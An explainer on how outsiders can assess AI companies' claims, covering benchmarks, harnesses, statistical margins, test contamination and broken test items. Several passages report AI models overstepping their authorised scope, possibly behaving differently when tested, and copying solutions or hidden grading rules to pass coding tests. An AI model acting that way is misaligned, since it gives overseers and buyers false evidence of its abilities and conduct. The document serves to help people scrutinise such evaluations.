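# How outsiders can check what AI companies say about their models and their industry

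## What evidence about AI can an outsider get?

Journalists, academics, civil servants, investors and prospective customers all judge AI systems and the companies that build them without working at one. Few of them can see how a company trained its AI or which test results it decided not to publish. They can read what the company does publish, compare it with other people's results, run their own tests, and look up public records such as financial filings.

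Most of this material is free, but a reader can't tell from a score of 98% alone whether it came from the company selling the product or from someone with no stake in it.

### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained AI program that produces answers or actions. Its *developer* is the company or group that trains and releases it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A chatbot is a product that combines a model with the instructions, tools and filters a company adds.

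A company can offer the same model as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply. A product can also use two models. When the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused a question, testers could let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 stayed at or near the top of the rankings when testers counted Opus 4.8's answers, but fell significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Both methods are defensible, since a customer cares about the whole product and a researcher may care about the model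 alone.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The *harness* is the software around the model during a test, including its prompt, tools, time limit and number of tries. Changing the harness can change a score a lot. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, lists 62.7% for the model under one harness and 99.9% under another.

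A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and safeguards. An *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its practices, sometimes by embedding staff in the company. Results are *first-party* if the model's developer reports them and *third-party* if anyone else does.

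### Four kinds of claim

People make claims about what a model can do, what it tends to do, how safe it is and what is happening in the industry. Evidence about one of these is often little use for judging the others. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, contains all four kinds of claim.

A model's *capability* is what it can do when testers push it to do its best. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A success under fair conditions is good evidence of a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because another prompt or a few more tries might have brought it out. For example, on SRE-Bench, where the model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt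 and 99.2% within four.

A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A single run shows almost nothing about it, so the evidence has to be a rate over many runs, in conditions close enough to real use for the rate to carry over. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very hard or impossible task and might overstep its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. Astra did so 0% of the time. This is evidence of how Astra behaves in that kind of situation. Whether it holds elsewhere depends partly on whether Astra recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

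A safety claim is broader than either, because it concerns the harm that could follow once people have the product. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score shows a strong capability that is also a safety concern. OpenAI placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework and released a version that refuses to write demonstration attacks. The safety of that release depends on how well the refusals and monitoring withstand people trying to get round them, which no capability score measures.

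Claims about the industry concern prices, spending, revenue and use, and the evidence for them is mostly records. Some of these claims are easy to check. OpenAI listed Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). Artificial Analysis, a testing company, calculated in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that this was 2.5 times the current price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

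A high score on one capability test may not predict how well a model does the work a buyer has in mind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the group's capability index, met its standard for an employee. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

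### Four questions for any piece of evidence

A reader with no technical training can assess evidence fairly well by asking who produced it, what they had access to, whether someone else could repeat the work, and who gains from the result.

It is usually easy to tell who produced a piece of evidence, and for some subjects outsiders produce most of it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of how developers and others report on these impacts, drew on 248 sources that appeared after a model's release. Of these, 211 were entirely third-party and 17 entirely first-party. In the other 20, a developer reported on both its own models and other companies' models. First-party results are still useful because a developer can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off, which few outsiders can do.

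Access to the test matters as well as access to the model. Someone who has seen the questions can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

To repeat a test, another group needs the model, the tasks and the settings. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, recommends that evaluators document their methods, specify the exact system they tested and report uncertainty. It also says they should withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Keeping the questions secret is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but it means readers must rely on whoever holds them.

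If a company has an interest in a result, anything it leaves out is likely to be unfavourable to it, though the result can still be true. Anything it reports against its own interest deserves extra weight, because it has little reason to invent it. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a problem, was harder to monitor for misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

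### One sentence from a launch announcement

Near the top of its announcement, OpenAI wrote, "Astra saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score." A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so high that the benchmark can no longer separate the best models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the 43 most difficult. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

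OpenAI produced the score. According to a note under its results tables, the company ran its GPT models in its research environment or through its API, the connection that programs use to send requests to a model, and output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. OpenAI also states there that each score is the highest at any effort setting. The table gives the unrounded figure as 97.6%. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and normally scores models on the other 41. Solving 40 of those 41 gives 97.6%, so the model probably solved all but one. Each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 corresponds to 36 problems, four fewer.

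OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a sceptic might suspect that leaked answers raise its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers an earlier version of the benchmark, in which OpenAI held 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions and only Epoch AI had the other 20. If leaked answers had raised OpenAI's scores, its models should have done better on the problems it held. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of those (7 of 28) and 55% of the withheld ones (11 of 20), though with so few problems the gap could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns an older model, and in June 2026 Epoch AI issued a major update to FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems.

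Epoch AI could repeat the test. Hardly anyone else could, since two public problems are too few to estimate anything.

OpenAI benefits from the claim that Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 because it sells the model. Epoch AI has a smaller interest in people treating its benchmark as the one that matters. These interests give little reason to doubt the result, but they are a reason to keep the claim narrow. OpenAI's opening line, which calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", is much broader. Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI printed nearly the same numbers further down its own page. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, Fable 5.1 leads with 70 to Astra's 67, but OpenAI's table has a dash for Fable 5.1's score. OpenAI may just not have had the figure when it made the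 table.

The sentence also credits Astra with having helped solve open problems in mathematics, a claim that needs a different kind of evidence. OpenAI published proofs of two further results alongside the announcement. One shows that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. A trained mathematician can check a proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on who paid for it. But readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much of the work the model did and how much the people around it did.

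### How much of the public record can anyone check?

For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They took the results from shared repositories, public leaderboards and direct contributions. They matched up the different names that sources use for the same model or test, and used software to check what each record disclosed.

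They first asked whether another tester could rerun the test. The standard was low, since a record for an ordinary benchmark needed only the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and the maximum length of the model's output. Tests in which a model carries out a task in many steps needed a few more settings. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required detail. Without such details, a second tester who gets a different score cannot tell whether the cause is a mistake or a difference in set-up. Developers did worse than outsiders on the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, developers' records included 0.0% of the basic fields and outsiders' records included 16.6%.

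Ghosh and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare that score with. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points on a scale of 0 to 100) in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. Three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

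The 51.9% figure is easy to misuse because it describes 181 groups, not chosen at random, from a corpus of about 50,000 combinations. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, the researchers found a divergence in only 7.2%. The five-point threshold also doesn't account for chance, and on a test as short as FrontierMath Tier 4, a difference of three problems in either direction is enough to cross it.

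Name-matching also adds error. In a hand-checked sample, the software identified models correctly 98.3% of the time but benchmarks only 77.4%. Merging two benchmarks by mistake creates false disagreements, and splitting one in two hides a second reporter and inflates the 98.2% figure. The corpus also leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest, most advanced models, and it omits anything nobody contributed or collected. The finding about missing details looks the most reliable of the three because it is so lopsided, though the import may have missed some details that the original documents contain.

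The researchers also have an interest, since they offer a remedy for the gaps they measured, but they have made their code and records public. The live version has since grown and changed its method. By November 2026, the tool's front page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, listed 134,652 combinations, of which 78% left some part of the set-up undisclosed, and a 21% rate of disagreement between parties. As EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* explains, the check now covers eight set-up items and skips any that do not apply to a given test, so these figures do not show that testers became more open.

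### Looking up a score

The tool is free and needs no technical knowledge. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* explains how a reader can open the Models page, pick a model and find the "Documented" badge near the top. A badge reading "36%, 14 / 39 reported" means that 14 of the model's 39 scores come with enough detail to rerun the test. Further down, "Who reports what" divides the results into first-party and third-party. In the June study's record for GPT-5, 27 of 213 results came from OpenAI and 186 from others.

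The default view ranks the model on each benchmark by the median of its reported scores. When there are only two reports, the median is halfway between them, a score nobody measured. The Researcher View is more useful in that case because it lists each source's score and settings separately. Anyone quoting a figure should include the snapshot date shown on every page, because the numbers change as the collection grows.

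When a company claims that its model leads on a benchmark and the collection has no independent result, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* suggests wording such as "the highest self-reported score". A missing result does not mean that the model failed, and because the collection is incomplete, an independent test may still exist elsewhere. The next place to look is the benchmark owner's website.

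## How is a benchmark score produced, and what does it measure?

A benchmark score is usually an average over a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. The people who build and run the test make many choices, and other reasonable choices can give a different score. GSM8K, an older benchmark of school arithmetic problems, is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### From tasks to an average

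A benchmark's builders first decide what they want to measure, then choose tasks to represent it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and uses word problems with short answers. The choice of tasks limits what the score can show. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a good AIME score does not predict how well a model performs on larger numbers.

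The tester then writes a prompt around each problem, perhaps asking the model to work step by step and finish with a single number. Testers sometimes revise this wording after a benchmark is in use. ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt for ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games, to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

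The harness supplies everything else the model works with. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator because they wanted to test reasoning more than arithmetic. A tester who leaves out the calculator runs a slightly different test under the same name.

The settings used to run the model also affect its score. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, so the model always gives its likelier answer and gets the first question right and the second wrong every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which this change alone raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

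Testers then grade the model's answers. The simplest method is to compare them with an answer key. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching is quick and consistent, but a strict grader may reject "1,000" when the key has "1000", and then the score partly measures formatting. If the answer is computer code, a program can run it and check whether it works correctly. Essays and advice have no single right answer, so testers ask people or another model to judge them. In the review, 17.1% of benchmarks used a model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings. A model judge makes errors and has biases, so testers need to compare its verdicts with those of people before relying on it.

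A benchmark score also depends on how the tester averages the results. If a model gets 90% of 150 easy questions right and 40% of 50 hard ones, its average over all the questions is 77.5%. If the tester instead averages the two percentages, giving each group equal weight, the score is 65%.

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring tasks that the model never finished. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts them as wrong. This rule is sensible, but it means a model that runs out of time or money loses points for being slow or expensive as well as for its mistakes.

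### One try or several

A one-try score shows how often the model succeeds when someone asks it once. A best-of-five score counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds, so it can be far higher. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of failing five independent tries is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so it solves the task at least once about 92% of the time.

This calculation works for a single task but not for a whole benchmark. A model that scores 40% overall might have a 40% chance on every task, in which case its best-of-five score would be about 92%. Or it might always solve the same 40% of tasks and never solve the others, in which case five tries would still give 40%. Most models fall somewhere between. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If it had an 88% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved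 99.98% of them, so some tasks were probably much harder for Astra than the rest.

Best-of-several scores suit jobs where the successful try is easy to pick out, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. Someone who receives five answers to a legal question, one of them correct, benefits little unless they can tell which one it is.

Testers can also average the scores from several tries. Unlike taking the best score, this does not bias the result upwards. It reduces only the noise that comes from the model answering the same question differently from one try to the next.

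### How the harness changes a result

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the median for people who completed each level, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model solved half the games. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

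OpenAI wrote that post because GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material so that the model can keep using it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

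ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compact long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported both scores for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and a similar gap for one of Google's models.

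| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness at 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's general results table puts GPT-6.2 ahead, with 100.00% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. These are probably adapter scores, because the table's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapter score. OpenAI and Anthropic could each truthfully say that its model beat the other's on ARC-AGI-3.

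Both harnesses are reasonable. ARC Prize argues that a shared interface gives a like-for-like comparison and that a truly general AI should cope with it. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, because that is what customers get. Those settings favour OpenAI, but the adapter score is also more useful to someone choosing a product, provided the product really uses them.

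GPT-6 Astra's high score needed both the harness and a better model, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. When OpenAI made similar harness changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the score reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every effort setting ARC Prize tried. It would also be wrong to compare GPT-5.6's 7.8% in ARC Prize's results table with GPT-6's 99.95% and credit the whole rise to the model. Under the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

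Differences in how developers run a test are harder to see on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Developers often use their own harnesses and change them between releases. They may give the model different tools or more time, or let it make several attempts and submit the most promising. A new model's higher score can therefore come partly from a better harness. Readers can look in the notes under a developer's results table for the harness, the number of attempts and any tasks the developer left out. If the notes give none of this, a difference of a few points between two companies' scores is weak evidence about the models.

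### How much of a gap could be chance?

Suppose that model A gets 84% of 200 questions right and model B gets 80%. Part of the gap may come from which 200 questions the test happens to contain. Miller treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The *standard error* measures how far a score on such a draw typically falls from the score on the whole pool. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

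√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For model A, 0.84 × 0.16 is 0.1344. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000672, and the square root of that is about 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. The same steps give 2.8 points for model B.

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval. Model A's score is 84%, give or take 5.1 points, and model B's is 80%, give or take 5.5. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true score.

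The margin on the gap is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is 1.96 × √(0.000672 + 0.000800), or about 7.5 points. The gap is 4 points, give or take 7.5, so the true difference could be anything from 11.5 points in A's favour to 3.5 points in B's. With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the margin falls to about 2.4 points and the interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4, which makes chance a poor explanation for A's lead. Ten times as many questions make the margin only about three times smaller, so short tests seldom separate models of similar ability. HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, has only 164 questions.

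When both models answered the same questions, an easier way to narrow the margin is to compare them question by question, as Miller recommends, so that only the questions on which they differ affect the result. A set with many questions that are hard for almost every model lowers both scores without affecting the gap much, and the 7.5-point margin doesn't account for this.

Suppose that, of the 200 questions, A alone gets 10 right and B alone gets 2 right. On the other 188 they are both right or both wrong. A is still ahead by 8 questions, or 4 points. A rough margin is twice the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of questions. With 12 disagreements, the margin is about 3.5 points (2 × √12 ÷ 200), so the lead is now larger than the margin. But if A alone got 24 right and B alone got 16, the lead would again be 4 points and the margin would be about 6.3, so the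 result could easily be chance. To calculate this margin, an outsider needs the results for each question, which a table of overall scores does not contain.

Averaging several tries at each question also shrinks the margin of error, up to a point. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, Miller calculates that four tries per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), which shrinks the margin by about 29%. Even unlimited tries would shrink it by only 42%, because the test would still contain the same questions.

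The simple formula can make a score look more certain than it is. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too, so the 2,500 results are not independent. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller got a standard error of 0.86 points from the simple formula and 1.62 after accounting for which questions were versions of the same problem.

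The formula also fails for perfect scores. If a model answers all 200 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. A common rule for such cases is to estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of questions, which here gives 1.5%.

Readers often have to calculate the margin of error themselves, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A margin of error accounts only for chance, not for wrong answers in the key, leaked questions, or a set of questions that poorly represents the ability in the benchmark's name.

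### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, uses the term *criteria* for things that are easy to measure directly, such as how often a model adds two numbers correctly. Intelligence and reasoning are *constructs*, abstract qualities that a tester can only infer from performance on tasks. Construct validity depends on the claim as well as the test. High arithmetic accuracy is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

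Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark builders deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model then screened out most of the rest, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

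Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some tasks invented for the test. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. This last figure is worrying because these were peer-reviewed papers whose whole purpose was to introduce a test.

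The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as ARC-AGI-3 and other recent tests. It is therefore better evidence about common practices in the field than about any particular benchmark a developer cites today.

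### Testing the claim that a model "reasons like a PhD"

Suppose a developer announces that its model "reasons like a PhD" because it scored 90% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A Stanford HAI guide uses GPQA as its main example of a respected test that people often cite to support inflated claims. The guide recommends asking what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Here the developer is claiming that the model reasons at the level of a trained scientist, but it tested how often the model picked the right option from a list.

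Researchers distinguish several types of validity when they assess whether a test supports the claim based on it. *Face validity* is whether the test looks right at first sight. GPQA does, because its questions are about advanced science. *Content validity* is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. The claim of PhD-level ability is weakest here, because someone with a PhD has chosen a question worth asking, designed a way to answer it, dealt with results that made no sense and defended the conclusions to other specialists. A multiple-choice test provides the question and includes the correct answer among the options.

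Two further types of validity concern how a benchmark's scores relate to scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that *convergent validity* means scores on benchmarks that measure the same ability should tend to rise and fall together. A model with a high GPQA score should also do well on other tests of scientific reasoning, including ones that aren't multiple choice. *Discriminant validity* requires the scores to agree less with scores on tests of different abilities. If GPQA scores followed scores on a test of memorised facts just as closely, it would be hard to tell whether GPQA was measuring reasoning or recall.

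*Predictive validity* is whether a score predicts performance later or elsewhere, and buyers usually care about it most. The best evidence would come from giving several models real research work and checking whether those with higher GPQA scores did it better. Hong's trial at Epoch AI is a reason for caution, because even the models with the highest index scores fell short on real work.

The words "like a PhD" also imply a comparison with people. To support it, the developer would need scores from scientists who answered the same questions, and would have to state whether the questions were in their own fields, how long they had and whether they could look things up. Only 32.4% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared their results with a human baseline.

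A developer with only a 90% score could fairly say that its model answered 90% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, using a stated harness and one try per question. The broader claim could still be true. Mathematics offers much stronger evidence than any multiple-choice score because, as Faisal notes, Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. The proof shows that a person and a model together can do mathematical research of the highest order. It is much weaker evidence that a model alone can plan a chemistry experiment, and a GPQA score adds little.

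## When is a published benchmark score misleading?

An accurately reported score can still mislead readers. The model's training data may have included the answers, or the test may mark correct work as wrong.

### Leaked questions

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. Outsiders can rarely check for it, because most leading companies keep their training data private.

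In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) caught some cases of training on benchmark problems without seeing the training data. They tested four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it once it has answered, but Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing. After solving a problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions, though none of this text was in the prompt. The output even included the original's misspelling "examble".

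The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the official answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. By this standard, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

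They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first to last when the averages are adjusted to remove credit for leaked questions. But the adjusted averages are not estimates of ability, since a model might have solved many of those questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100% to 3.66%, which is surely too low. If ERNIE could have earned about 70% of the lost credit without having seen the questions, it would still have come first, even against the other models' original averages. The study gives good reason to disregard ERNIE's lead but doesn't establish that ERNIE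 is the weakest of the four models.

Finding test answers in a model's training data doesn't prove that the company put them there on purpose. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports that the company trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens. Copies of popular tests could go unnoticed in so much text. Baidu offers the model as a starting point for other developers, so any leaked answers could also affect the scores of models they build from it and release under different names.

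The method can miss leaks, because a model may have learned a question without reciting it under these conditions. It can also report leaks that didn't happen. WinoGrande, a language test, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one can often guess the other. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of it.

Outsiders can check whether a benchmark's answers were public before the developer trained the model, and whether anyone has tested the model on newly written questions of the same kind. If the model scores much lower on new questions that are equally difficult, the published score may be misleading.

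### Faulty questions

In each SWE-bench task, the model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Those tests come from the people who fixed the original bug, so they sometimes check details that the description never mentions. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and in 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

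OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description had left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. One task's tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a model could solve the problem as described and still fail.

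The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model kept failing and where faults are most likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, which would have left them little room to improve.

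Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for signs of memorisation. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled another, including a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change for a third from only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the official fixes and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI didn't publish how often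 this happened, so the audit doesn't show how many points memorisation added to any model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

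Three months later, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team from Scale AI and the developer Reflection AI, published a repaired version of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), though not all of these tasks had been broken. For 223, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, and another 15 got new wording that fixed no defect. The team also found that one leading model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth 15.6 percentage points on the original benchmark.

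Faulty tests can also make scores too high. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to the top 30 submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions the old ones accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

Searching for a benchmark's name with "audit", "errata" or "v2" will often turn up problems like these. Readers should then check which version a developer used. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but some of the difference between that score and 80.3% on the original comes from repairs to the benchmark rather than progress.

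### Training aimed at the test

Even without the actual questions, a developer can try to raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar ones, tuning it to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. Critics call this *benchmaxxing*. Like a student practising on past papers, the model may learn something useful or may just get better at that test.

One way to check whether a benchmark score is misleading is to change the tasks slightly and test the model again. MaxxBench alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, the score of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Drops this large are consistent with the models having specialised too narrowly, though the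 changes may also have made the tasks harder.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also seemed to reflect hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. During normal work, it mentioned rules that were missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. When researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions for a task that involves writing a harmony in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges used by the hidden test. Any single case is weak evidence, because those ranges might have come from music textbooks and an AI judge made the overall counts. The gap between the two versions is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the newer one was exposed to some of the hidden test material itself.

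A developer can top a leaderboard that combines several tests by training on only some of them. Suppose model A scores 80% on each of ten tests, model B scores 70%, and training on a test would raise B's score there to 100%. Training on four tests would then raise B's average to 82%, above A's 80%. Some leaderboards instead rank models by *mean win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. To beat A on that measure, B would need training on six tests, because the margin of each win doesn't count.

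*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates, for each model on real leaderboards, how many subjects its developer would need to train on to reach first place. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, the median was 16 subjects (28%) when models were ranked by plain average and 44.5 (78%) when they were ranked by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the medians were 13 (54%) and 22 (92%). The calculation assumes that training on one subject leaves the other scores unchanged. A developer might need fewer subjects if the training also helped with related ones.

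These numbers measure how easily someone could rig a leaderboard. They aren't evidence that anyone has, but they give outsiders a reason to look at the separate scores behind an average. A lead that comes from a few famous tests deserves more suspicion than one spread across many.

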